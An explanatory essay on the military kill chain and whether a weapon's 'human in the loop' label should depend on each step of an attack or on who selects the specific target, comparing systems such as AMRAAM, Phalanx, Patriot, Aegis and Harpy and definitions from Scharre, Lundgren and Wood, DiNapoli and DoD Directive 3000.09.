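# Human involvement at each step of the kill chain, and which step should classify a weapon

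## The six steps of an attack and the three labels for human involvement

Armed forces call the sequence of tasks in an attack a kill chain. The usual American list has six steps: find (notice a possible target), fix (establish what and where it is), track (keep watch on it), target (decide to attack it), engage (strike it) and assess (check the result). The Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, says in *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023) that planners use these steps to build forces for combat and assign them tasks.

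People can carry out many of these tasks, and machines increasingly can too. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces this automation, which came one part of an attack at a time, back to May 1943. American forces then first used an air-dropped torpedo that, after people had begun the attack, listened for German submarines and steered itself towards them. By the late 1950s the United States was building SAGE, an air defence network that mostly automated the earlier part of an attack. It turned radar reports into tracks of aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the attack.

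Public debate about such weapons uses three labels: a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". A loop here is one decision or function in which a person may act, supervise or be absent. A six-step attack contains several loops, and governments and scholars disagree about which one should classify a weapon.

### From find to assess

The list of steps began as a slogan. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then Chief of Staff of the US Air Force, predicted that within a few decades it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reports that General John Jumper, then head of the service's Air Combat Command, wanted the abbreviation F2T2EA for a "bumper sticker". The list has since become doctrine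 for all the American services, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) includes charts for the individual steps. NATO's version, F2T2E2A, adds "exploit" between engage and assess, and appears in a passage of *AJP-3.9* (2016) where Italy records a reservation. The extra step comes after the strike, so it has little bearing on who decided to strike.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (the edition before the May 2026 revision) explains most clearly what happens at each step.

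Finding is the search for anything that might be worth attacking. Commanders set priorities among kinds of target and name areas to watch, and sensors cover those areas. The Air Force warns commanders not to task sensors without an idea of what they may collect, so some human choice lies behind even an automatic detection. Anything detected is only a candidate, which the next step examines more closely. If the sensors miss something, it never enters the chain. A false detection does less harm as long as the next step exposes it, though it ties up sensors in the meantime.

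Fixing a target means identifying it and locating it precisely. Staff turn more sensors on the candidate and combine the data until they have an identity, a position precise enough to fire at, a priority, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable, all of which they pass to the next step. An error here is dangerous because a wrong identity can pass through every later step as an established fact. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. He uses the finding to argue for better machine identification, but a count of human errors doesn't show whether machines would make fewer. It does show that having a person at this step doesn't guarantee a correct identification.

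Tracking keeps the target's location and identity up to date, since the target may move before the strike. The step starts with a confirmed target and its location, and produces a continuous track, a refined identification and an updated estimate of the time available. If the sensors lose the target, staff may have to fix it again, and possibly find it again. It is more dangerous for a sensor to switch to a similar vehicle nearby, because staff may not notice and the remaining steps then proceed against the wrong vehicle. Analysts can also use tracking to reconstruct where a target has been. In Iraq and Afghanistan, they used recorded sensor data to follow attackers back to the place they had come from, such as a base camp.

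In the fourth step, "target," staff work out whether to attack, with what, and on whose approval. They check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fight), and the lists of places that they may not strike or may strike only under certain conditions. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property, match available weapons to the effect they want, and obtain approval to engage. They also specify what they will need to know after the attack. This can be the longest of the six steps. Haste leads to the wrong munition or an unsuitable direction of attack, and a poor estimate of civilian harm leads a commander to approve a strike that he or she would otherwise have refused.

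In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. The weapon then attacks the target while a headquarters monitors. Staff can correct earlier mistakes until the weapon attacks, but after that they can only find out about them.

In the assessment step, staff check sensor reports from after the strike against the questions they set beforehand, then recommend whether to attack again. A mistake can leave an enemy weapon in action or send a second strike where none was needed. It can be difficult to tell whether a target was destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, a full count of the Serb armour and artillery destroyed required experts to visit the sites, because some hits might have been on decoys and Serb forces might have dragged damaged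 vehicles away.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in the Iraq war that took about an hour from sighting to impact. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Roughly four fifths of the hour had passed before the bomber turned towards the target, so its crew had at most twelve minutes to consider the sighting.

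The six steps do not always happen one after another. The U.S. Air Force describes the process as iterative and sometimes parallel, and a single armed drone may find and fix a target almost at once, then go through the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval. Identification is especially hard to assign to one step. It is the main purpose of the fix step, but tracking refines it and someone confirms it again at the engage step. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that an entity, known by its function and location, is a valid military objective. In its reservation to the earlier NATO edition, Italy placed that judgement in the fix step for quick attacks. A label for a whole weapon leaves unclear where identification happens.

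### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Strictly speaking, the six steps belong to what the armed forces call dynamic targeting, which covers attacks on targets that appear, or that staff identify, too late for the regular plan. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have developed in advance and included in a plan or in the air tasking order, the schedule of air missions that normally covers one day. In NATO, such targets pass through several planning phases and lists before anyone flies. The two kinds of targeting differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with moving ones. The steps are the same in substance. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) likewise presents dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission. But timing matters a good deal for human involvement. Detailed planning for a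 day's air missions generally begins 72 hours ahead, so the person who approved a deliberate target may have done so days before the weapon left the aircraft. In a dynamic attack, someone with far less time to think may give approval only minutes before.

### In, on and out of the loop

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons, defined the three labels in 2014 in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*. A human is in the loop when the machine performs a function for some time, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. A human is on the loop when the machine performs the function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the machine performs the function by itself and no person can intervene. Many writers call these arrangements semi-autonomous, human-supervised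 autonomous and fully autonomous.

Being on the loop is a weaker safeguard than it may sound. Once a crew activates certain modes of the American Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, the systems fire at incoming threats that fit set parameters without further human action. The crew can shut the system down, but Scharre points out that they may not know it is malfunctioning until it has attacked something it should not have. A human on the loop can therefore have the power to intervene but lack the time or information to use it.

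Scharre observes that people use "autonomy" for three different ideas, which causes part of the confusion over the labels. The first is the relationship between human and machine in command and control, which the three labels describe. The second is the machine's complexity. In that sense, a tripwire or an old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable thermostat is automated, and some people reserve "autonomous" for a machine that learns or otherwise behaves in ways nobody could predict by inspecting its code. The third is the task the machine performs.

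These ideas vary independently. A land mine and a toaster are both simple machines that run with no human in the loop once someone has set them going. They differ in their task, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in risk. A machine's complexity also doesn't determine who is in command, since a very complex computer may only display a suggestion and wait. The same machine can have different relationships to its operator for different tasks, as when it steers its own route to a destination that a person chose. Scharre concludes that calling a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the task is "meaningless". His own definitions support this, because each concerns the performance of "a function" and is incomplete until someone specifies which function.

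Scharre's list of the functions in an attack, which he does not claim is complete, includes acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator, aiming, selecting specific targets, ranking them, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. Most fit in the first five steps of the kill chain. None corresponds to assessment, perhaps because assessment comes after the harm.

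An air-to-air missile fired at an aircraft beyond visual range can fairly be given opposite labels, depending on the step of the attack. A computer identifies potential targets, usually from radar data, and presents them to a pilot who has neither a direct view nor an image of them. The pilot considers a target's altitude and speed, its response to electronic identification signals and the general situation, then decides whether to attack, so a human is in the loop at the target step. In one version of the weapon, the missile then flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for something that meets its parameters. The pilot relies on tactics to make sure that only the intended aircraft are within the seeker's view and cannot recall the missile, so the human is out of the loop during the last part of the engage step. Scharre classes this missile as a weapon with a human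 in the loop, which is consistent because he specifies that the human is in the loop for choosing the particular aircraft.

Much of the debate leaves out the qualification because the usual definition already supplies it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes a "standard view", shared by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars, on which a weapon is autonomous when it can select and engage targets, its "critical functions", without human intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) likewise finds that most definitions are based on selecting and engaging. In effect, these definitions treat the two functions as a single task and classify a weapon by the human's role in that task. Under this convention, a weapon may navigate, search and track entirely by itself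 and still have a human in the loop, provided a person picks the target. Software that only recommends targets to people falls outside the definition because it applies no force.

The convention has much in its favor because it directs attention to the choice of who or what will be attacked, which Scharre thinks is the right place to look. But it is still a decision to count some steps and disregard others, and readers can't tell this from the phrase "human in the loop". Of the two verbs, "select" and "engage", only "engage" is one of the six steps, and Sari notes that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. A reader who knows that a person selects a weapon's targets may still not know who found them, who identified them, or at which step the person selected them.

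A single label for a whole weapon is clear when the same label applies to all six steps. As Sari describes it, the Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles, searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the kill without operator input during the engagement. It therefore doesn't matter which step its label refers to. A table that gives each of the six steps one of the three labels (a step table) can take 3⁶ = 729 forms, but all the steps agree in only three of them. Many of the rest would never occur in a real weapon. For any that do, a single label fits some steps but not others, and the labels themselves don't specify which step a label on the whole weapon describes.

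## The view that each step needs its own label

Giving each step its own label would avoid this disagreement. The argument for doing so starts from the claim that a machine is autonomous only in performing a particular function. Designers automate the functions in an attack separately, so one weapon may perform some of them alone and leave others to a person. A single label for the whole weapon must then either describe one step without naming it or combine several steps and omit the differences between them. Either way, readers who want to know what people do during an attack have to look at the individual steps.

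### Autonomy as a property of functions

The first claim is mostly about how to use the word "autonomous." Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, repeat Scharre's earlier point that the word means little until someone names the task. The engineering account that Lundgren and Wood adopt has the same consequence, because it holds that autonomy always relates to some goal and to a control mechanism for reaching it.

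Some people use "autonomous" differently. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved it for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which is a capacity of the whole machine, though the ministry has since softened this definition. Philosophers and lawyers often reserve it for agents who make their own choices and can answer for them. In either sense a weapon could be autonomous without reference to any function, and the argument would fail at the start. Lundgren and Wood reply that machines so far only execute processes, however elaborate, so none is autonomous in the philosophical sense. That is a good reply if the question is who does what in an attack, but it would not satisfy someone who worries mainly about how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, which Scharre treats as a separate idea.

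The fullest count available suggests that designers do automate functions separately. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 381 military systems. Of these, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the status of 11 was unclear. Autonomy was most often used for movement, with 277 systems able to steer themselves in some way, if only by following a person or a list of coordinates. Targeting came next with 154 systems. Fewer systems had autonomous functions for processing intelligence (56), working with other machines or with troops (55), or looking after their own condition, such as refuelling (42). A system can appear in several of these groups, but at least 123 of the 277 that could steer themselves had no automated targeting on record, because only 154 systems in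 the survey had it.

The 154 systems with automated targeting all had software that recognises targets, but they also differed widely in how the decision to fire was made. In 50 of them, the software could find, track and rank targets, but a person decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement, and most of these defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles while people supervised. For 31 more, public sources did not reveal whether the system could fire by itself. The other 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that passed information about targets to someone else.

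Boulanin and Verbruggen drew on company websites, press reports and YouTube videos. They covered only twelve large arms-producing countries, and they left out missiles and torpedoes because surveying those properly would have required a separate study. The proportions therefore describe a sample from April 2017 and may be quite inaccurate for today's arsenals. But the survey does support the weaker finding that mixed arrangements are common, which is enough for the argument.

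Human involvement can also vary within a single weapon. The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun that its maker, DODAAM, designed to detect people, warn them and shoot them without help. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave the gun three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. In the second, an operator supervises and can override the gun, and in the third, nobody supervises it. DODAAM told a reporter that every customer used the first mode. The gun searches for people the same way in all three modes, which differ only in how humans are involved in the later steps.

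### The AMRAAM missile, step by step

The AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered American service in 1991, is a useful test because few people think of it as an autonomous weapon. An article in the magazine Providence describes how a fighter pilot uses it. Scharre's example of a missile fired beyond visual range showed that two steps can need opposite labels. Going through all six steps shows that the missile does a lot in the short time the pilot is out of the loop.

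In the *find* step, the pilot uses the aircraft's radar to pick up a "track", a radar contact that the system follows over time. The radar senses the contact, but the process goes no further until the pilot acts on it, so the pilot is in the loop.

In the *fix* step, the pilot determines that the track is hostile. The pilot is in the loop here too, and this judgement settles what the missile will later attack.

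*Track.* The radar keeps the track up to date while the pilot decides what to do. *Providence* does not describe this step separately. Presumably the pilot watches the display and can drop the track, which would put the pilot on the loop.

*Target.* The pilot decides to attack this track and releases the missile. The pilot is in the loop.

In the "engage" step, the missile flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best geometry for an intercept. The pilot is out of the loop during this step.

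*Assess.* The missile has destroyed itself by now, so a person has to judge whether the enemy aircraft is gone, probably from radar or from what the pilot can see. That puts a person in the loop, though this is again an inference, because the account in *Providence* ends with the intercept.

*Providence* concludes that whether the AMRAAM has a human in the loop "depends entirely upon where we draw the loop". This ambiguity can matter because the missile does more than choose its own course. It also searches a volume of space, accepts a contact there as the one it was sent after, and follows it, which amounts to a small find, fix and track inside the engage step. If a second aircraft has strayed into that volume, the missile's radar may accept the wrong one, so the pilot's absence from the loop matters more in a crowded sky.

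The missile's flight also shows that the six steps can be divided further. Lundgren and Wood observe that the find step alone can involve gathering data, assessing it and flagging whatever looks hostile, and that a machine might do any of these without the others. If every step needs a label, the same reasoning could require a label for every part of every step, and so on without end. It is sensible to stop when a finer division would no longer change anyone's decision about the weapon. The six steps are convenient because armed forces already plan with them.

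### A step table for six arrangements

The table below compares the AMRAAM with some other weapons. "In" also covers a step that a person carries out directly. An asterisk marks a label inferred from how the weapon works. The other labels are based on descriptions in the sources named, which are not organized by these six steps.

| Weapon and mode | Find | Fix | Track | Target | Engage | Assess | Sources |
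|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRAAM | In | In | On* | In | Out | In* | Providence |
| Phalanx | On | On | On | On | On | On | Boulanin and Verbruggen; Sari for assess |
| Patriot or Aegis, operator approves launches | On | On | On | In | On | In* | Boulanin and Verbruggen |
| Patriot or Aegis, automatic | On | On | On | On | On | On* | Boulanin and Verbruggen |
| Harpy | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | In* | Boulanin and Verbruggen |
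| Remotely piloted drone with a missile its crew can redirect | In* | In* | In* | In | On | In* | Scharre and Horowitz; Boulanin and Verbruggen for engage |

The Phalanx gun has the same label at every step. Its computer checks whether a radar contact is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its path, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. Guns of this type seldom have the equipment that larger systems use to recognise friendly aircraft. The fix step is therefore only a check on path and speed, which is much less than the AMRAAM pilot's judgement that a track is hostile. Boulanin and Verbruggen found little public information on how crews run such guns, and they assume that supervised automatic fire is the normal mode.

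Patriot, a land-based system, and Aegis, a ship-based one, take two rows each because each has two modes. One is the automatic fire described earlier, and in the other the operator must approve every launch. Both modes use the same radar and computer. The important difference is at the target step, where switching to automatic fire moves a person from in the loop to on the loop. Crews reserve Aegis's fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. For Patriot, the choice of mode depends on what the threat is and how close it has come. A label for "Patriot" therefore describes a setting, which the crew may have changed since the last engagement.

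Harpy is an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one. It needs no human input after launch, so many people say it selects its own targets. It destroys itself in the attack and can't inspect the damage, so any assessment has to come from another source. The row also omits the decisions people make beforehand about where weapons of this type will search, for how long and for what kind of target, because the table begins with the search.

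The drone's row is based on a remark by Scharre and Horowitz that such aircraft have relatively little automation and that a person controls any use of their weapons. The entry under "engage" depends on the missile, because crews can redirect some guided missiles in flight but not "fire-and-forget" ones. If the drone carried a fire-and-forget missile, that entry would change to "out", and the row would differ from the AMRAAM's only at the track step.

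Only two rows, Phalanx and the automatic mode of Patriot and Aegis, have the same label for all six steps, and the second depends on an inferred entry. A single label describes these two well enough, but it leaves something out for the other four.

### From 729 combinations to three labels

Giving the whole weapon a single label means reducing the 729 possible step tables to one of three labels. Unless all six steps have the same label, this requires a rule for deriving the weapon's label from the table.

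People who call a weapon "human in the loop" rarely state their rule for choosing which step decides the label, but at least four are plausible. The label could depend on the step with the least human involvement, on the theory that a process is only as controlled as its least controlled part. It could depend on the step with the most, so that any human involvement counts. Or it could depend only on the target step, or only on the engage step. The next table shows which label the AMRAAM would receive under each rule, and how many of the 729 combinations would receive each label.

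| Rule | AMRAAM | Labelled "in" | Labelled "on" | Labelled "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least human involvement | Out | 1 | 63 | 665 |
| Any human involvement | In | 665 | 63 | 1 |
| Target step | In | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| Engage step | Out | 243 | 243 | 243 |

The AMRAAM is "in the loop" under two rules and "out of the loop" under the other two, though nobody disputes the facts about the missile.

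Under the first rule, the least-involvement rule, a weapon gets "in" only if a person is in the loop at all six steps, which is one combination. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations in which every step is either in or on, so removing that one leaves 63 for "on". The remaining 665 contain at least one "out". The second rule, the any-involvement rule, reverses these counts, with 665 combinations for "in", 63 for "on" and one for "out". These counts treat every combination as equally likely, which is not true of real arsenals, so they describe the rules and not the world's weapons. But they show how lopsided the two rules are. The least-involvement rule places almost everything out of the loop, including any missile that its crew can't recall. The any-involvement rule places almost everything in the loop, even Harpy, because somebody may look at the damage afterwards.

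The first two rules give the same answer only when all six steps have the same label, because only then are the least and the most human involvement equal. For each of the other 726 combinations, at least two of the four rules conflict. The target-step and engage-step rules give the same answer for 243 combinations, a third of the total.

A sceptic can reply that every label leaves out information, and that people use labels for exactly that reason. Defenders of step labels therefore have to show that the lost information matters, and Lundgren and Wood give an example. They think it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find a target and then hand the tracking to a person. Suppose one weapon has a person in the loop at the find step and out of it at the track step, a second weapon has the reverse, and the two are otherwise the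 same. All four rules give them identical labels, because each has one "in" and one "out" across these two steps. The difference that worries Lundgren and Wood appears only in the step table.

### Lundgren and Wood's schema

If a single label leaves out too much, a better definition might name the steps. Lundgren and Wood propose such a definition after criticising the existing ones.

Lundgren and Wood criticize, among other things, the "standard view", which classifies a weapon by whether it selects and engages targets. They argue that, read literally, this test covers animals trained for war and even soldiers. It also excludes a weapon that has broken down, because a broken weapon can't select anything, so a regulation that used these words might stop applying during a malfunction. The point about soldiers is rather strained, since nobody "activates" a soldier, and a few extra words would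 fix both problems. The more serious complaint is that the standard view is too broad, since it covers land mines, missiles that home in on radars and systems that shoot down other missiles, some of them decades old. Lundgren and Wood add that it might even cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda, if picking them out counts as selecting and messaging them counts as engaging. A definition this broad may serve for basic principles of human control, but it is of little use for rules that should treat a mine and an interceptor differently.

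Lundgren and Wood are harsher about what they call the "demanding view", which narrows the category of autonomous weapons by adding conditions. Their main example is Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, under which an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal and is deployed to exert kinetic force on a physical object or person. Each condition excludes weapons that seem to belong in the category. The requirement of kinetic force excludes systems that jam communications. More oddly, the requirement about the purpose of deployment means that an armed drone would not be an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight but would become one in mid-air if its supervisors switched it to strike mode.

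Lundgren and Wood also argue that this definition settles the moral debate in advance. A weapon that rewrote its own programming could not pass the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, so a definition that included this ability would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. This objection seems overstated, because in the wording they quote, the system "may" be able to change its own rules but does not have to be. It must be able to change its internal states, but that need not involve learning, since an ordinary tracking computer changes its internal state whenever it updates a target's position. The old British definition is a better example of what they fear, because it was so demanding that the government could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

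Their proposal begins with a base definition close to the standard view: a machine-based weapon that, once activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Anyone writing a definition can then add what their purpose requires, such as whether the weapon attacks people or objects, whether its designers meant it to kill, or whether it operates in a swarm. For the dispute about steps, the important addition is a pair of blanks that they must fill in, "[with autonomy of level n] in [functions x, y, z]". The AMRAAM would then be a missile with full autonomy in acquiring and intercepting a target that a pilot has designated. Patriot in its automatic mode would be a system with supervised autonomy in detecting, tracking, choosing and engaging incoming threats. Both descriptions are longer than "human in the loop", but they specify which functions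 are autonomous.

The schema still needs some work. The template has room for only one level of autonomy across all the functions listed, although Lundgren and Wood say that levels can differ between functions. A weapon with a person on the loop at one step and out of it at another would need the phrase for the level of autonomy twice. They also decline to set a scale for the levels, for which the three loop labels are an obvious candidate. More awkwardly, the functions in the blanks replace "identify, select, and engage" from the base definition. A refinement should narrow a category, but this one can widen it, since a weapon that did nothing by itself except track targets would fail the base definition and satisfy the refined one. The schema can describe any weapon clearly, but whether that weapon counts as an "autonomous weapon" depends on which functions the schema's users agree to include.

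### DiNapoli's case against the loop

Some critics would go further and drop the concept of the loop altogether. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the concept suited simpler machines with a single decision cycle and is no longer useful. He wants the Department of Defense to stop using it to evaluate artificial intelligence.

Part of DiNapoli's case supports labelling by function. One of his examples is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The same problem arises with the "loyal wingman", an unmanned combat aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot's role to calling plays in American football.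 DiNapoli asks whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop, and what happens to the label if the unmanned aircraft departs from its mission to deal with a sudden threat. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli expects such disputes to get worse as one general-purpose program takes over jobs that used to need several tools.

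That expectation is also a problem for the step table, which assumes that one can tell the steps apart. A single program might detect an object, classify it and choose it for attack in one calculation, with no visible boundary between finding and targeting. The table still works if its columns stand for moments when a person could act, whatever the software does internally. One can still ask whether anyone could have stopped the weapon between detection and firing. If nobody could, several columns get the same label.

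Two of DiNapoli's other criticisms are more serious. He points out that the term "in the loop" has no minimum standard for what the person contributes, so it covers both someone who understands the situation and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. His example is C-RAM, a system that protects bases by shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target but has very little time before the gun fires, and a former operator said that this kind of involvement starts to reach the limits of human reaction. A step table would record only "in" at the target step. Replacing one label with six does not solve this problem, because none of the six shows how much time or information the person had.

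He also argues that focusing on the loop draws attention away from the people who designed the machine. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Design matters in weapons too, because somebody has to decide in advance what a missile's computer will recognise as a tank. The step table also leaves out designers' decisions, as Harpy's row showed.

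Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting the colleague to act, whereas in an engineer's control loop an instruction travels back to the machine. A company or an army can therefore claim a human in the loop when the person merely receives reports. Wilson and colleagues also object that the metaphor reduces a space with many dimensions to movement along one. They write about automated decisions in general and offer no measurements of weapons, but the complaint applies to any table that uses the three labels loosely. The labels are safer if "in" always means that the machine stops and waits, because a person who only receives reports then doesn't qualify.

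DiNapoli would replace the loop with a standard of meaningful human control that applies to the whole system of people and machines, from development to use. Someone who favours step labels could accept this, because a table can show only when people act, and other evidence has to establish whether they could act well.

### Whether a ban can manage without a single label

The main objection to step labels is practical, because six separate labels don't give a yes-or-no answer to the legal questions about a weapon. A treaty that bans autonomous weapons has to settle whether a given weapon is lawful, and a rule that requires official approval has to settle whether the weapon needs it.

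As *Providence* explains, Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to undergo a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The review panel consists of two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive's definition determines which projects go to the panel, based on whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. If an official instead labelled each step separately, and reported that a weapon was "on the loop for three steps and in it for the rest", the official would still have to decide whether the weapon needed the review.

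The reply is that definitions may differ by purpose. Lundgren and Wood compare two ways of defining a yellow Labrador. A geneticist may need the genes that determine the colour of its coat, while for most people it is enough to call it a dog traditionally used to retrieve hunted birds. Both are good definitions for somebody. In the same way, one step table can serve several yes-or-no rules, as long as each rule states which steps it counts. Three rules applied to the six rows above show how this would work:

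- A rule against weapons with no possible human intervention at either the target or the engage step would catch only Harpy.
- A rule that required a person in the loop at the target step would catch Harpy, Phalanx and the automatic mode of Patriot and Aegis.
- A rule against weapons that nobody can stop during the engage step would catch Harpy and the AMRAAM, along with a drone that carried fire-and-forget missiles.

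Each of these rules gives a definite answer for every weapon, and anyone can see where they differ. A government that proposes a ban would have to defend its choice of step openly instead of leaving it implicit in the word "autonomous". The objection shows that step labels can't replace classification, but it gives no reason to classify a weapon without looking at the steps first. Boulanin and Verbruggen similarly recommended in 2017 that the United Nations talks discuss autonomy in weapon systems instead of autonomous weapons as a general category.

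The reply works better for a defence ministry than for a treaty. A ministry can use one definition for legal review and another for training without harm. The parties to a treaty need the same definition, as the United Nations talks have shown, and each party has weapons it would like to keep. If definitions may vary with purpose, a government can choose the purpose that exempts its own arsenal. Lundgren and Wood recognise this danger and suggest that the interested parties draw up definitions together and be honest about their political aims, but they offer no way to ensure that honesty.

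A yes-or-no rule must also specify whether it applies to what a weapon can do or to how its crew uses it. The American definition covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets by itself, so Patriot meets it even when an operator approves every launch. The Super aEgis II meets it too, although its customers are said to keep it in the mode that needs a password. A rule about use would exempt both until someone changed the setting, and an outside inspector would have trouble detecting the change. A rule about capability avoids that difficulty, but it treats an army that always requires approval the same as one that never does. A step table with a separate row for each mode shows negotiators how the modes differ. They could then ban a weapon's least supervised mode, or allow the weapon if its makers remove that mode.

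## The view that choosing the specific target decides the label

A yes-or-no rule for autonomy has to count some steps of an attack and disregard the rest. Scharre and Horowitz would classify a weapon by who chooses the specific target. They call it semi-autonomous if a person has decided to attack a particular ship or group of tanks, however much of the remaining work a machine does, and autonomous if it goes out to attack something that nobody has picked out. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, draws the line in the same place.

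### Why the choice of target counts for more than homing

Machines have tracked targets, homed in on them and timed explosions for decades, with little objection. The German navy's Zaunkönig torpedo, from the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller using two underwater microphones. Submarine crews found an enemy ship and aimed the torpedo at it, rather than firing into open water and hoping a ship would turn up. The microphones corrected the aim. Scharre and Horowitz therefore compare the torpedo to a rock or an arrow with a sensor added. They also argue that guided weapons have given people more control over force, because a crew that can hit one floor of a building does not need to bomb the whole city.

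A crew that fires a homing missile has judged a particular aircraft hostile, whereas a crew that sends an autonomous weapon to search an area for enemy radars has considered a type of equipment and a region. The second crew may have good grounds for thinking that any such radar is a lawful target, but they can't weigh the surroundings of the radar that the weapon will hit, because they don't know which one it will be. Scharre and Horowitz suggest "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as clearer names for the two classes.

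On this view, a weapon can become far more sophisticated without changing class. A missile might steer around air defences, or tell a tank from a lorry by its shape, and still be semi-autonomous if it uses these abilities only to reach the tank that a person chose.

Scharre and Horowitz also make an argument that is weaker than the one about the decision at launch. They assume that autonomous weapons, whatever they are, mostly do not exist yet, and they reject definitions that cover large numbers of existing weapons. Someone who thinks that homing missiles already raise a problem has no reason to accept that assumption. Scharre and Horowitz's own definition doesn't fully fit it either. They count at least 30 countries that have or are developing defensive systems that can choose targets under supervision, and they treat these systems as an exception. Crews work beside the systems and can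 disable them by hand, and the systems fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people. Those are good reasons to worry less about the systems, but none concerns who selects the target. The argument about the decision at launch does not depend on how many such weapons exist.

Scharre and Horowitz also do not claim that who selects the target shows how dangerous a weapon is. They point out that a fixed gun on a border differs in risk from a machine that patrols a wide area, and that a malfunctioning bomber can destroy more than a malfunctioning machine gun. Two autonomous weapons can therefore differ more in risk than an autonomous weapon and a semi-autonomous one.

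### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), so the agreement between the directive and his writing is not independent support for either.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This is the current wording, as quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026); the 2012 text had "a human operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text, is designed so that people can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon therefore counts as autonomous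 whether the person is on the loop for target selection or out of it.

The 2012 text, which Scharre and Horowitz reproduce, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may automate other tasks, from acquiring and tracking possible targets to homing in, as long as a person still decides which targets to attack.

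In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST mentions it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field, but under the directive a semi-autonomous weapon may do all of those things. Bullfrog's classification depends on whether a person picks the specific target before the gun fires, which the list of automated functions doesn't specify.

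The Future of Life Institute quotes Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, who asks whether "select" means anything different from "detect". The 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or a specific group of targets "is to be engaged". By that definition, a radar that shows forty aircraft on a screen has detected them but has not selected any. The definition helps less with a weapon that attacks whatever matches its settings, because the weapon makes no separate determination after detecting a target. Scharre and Horowitz avoid this difficulty by defining both classes by what a person has or has not decided, so nobody has to find a decision inside the machine.

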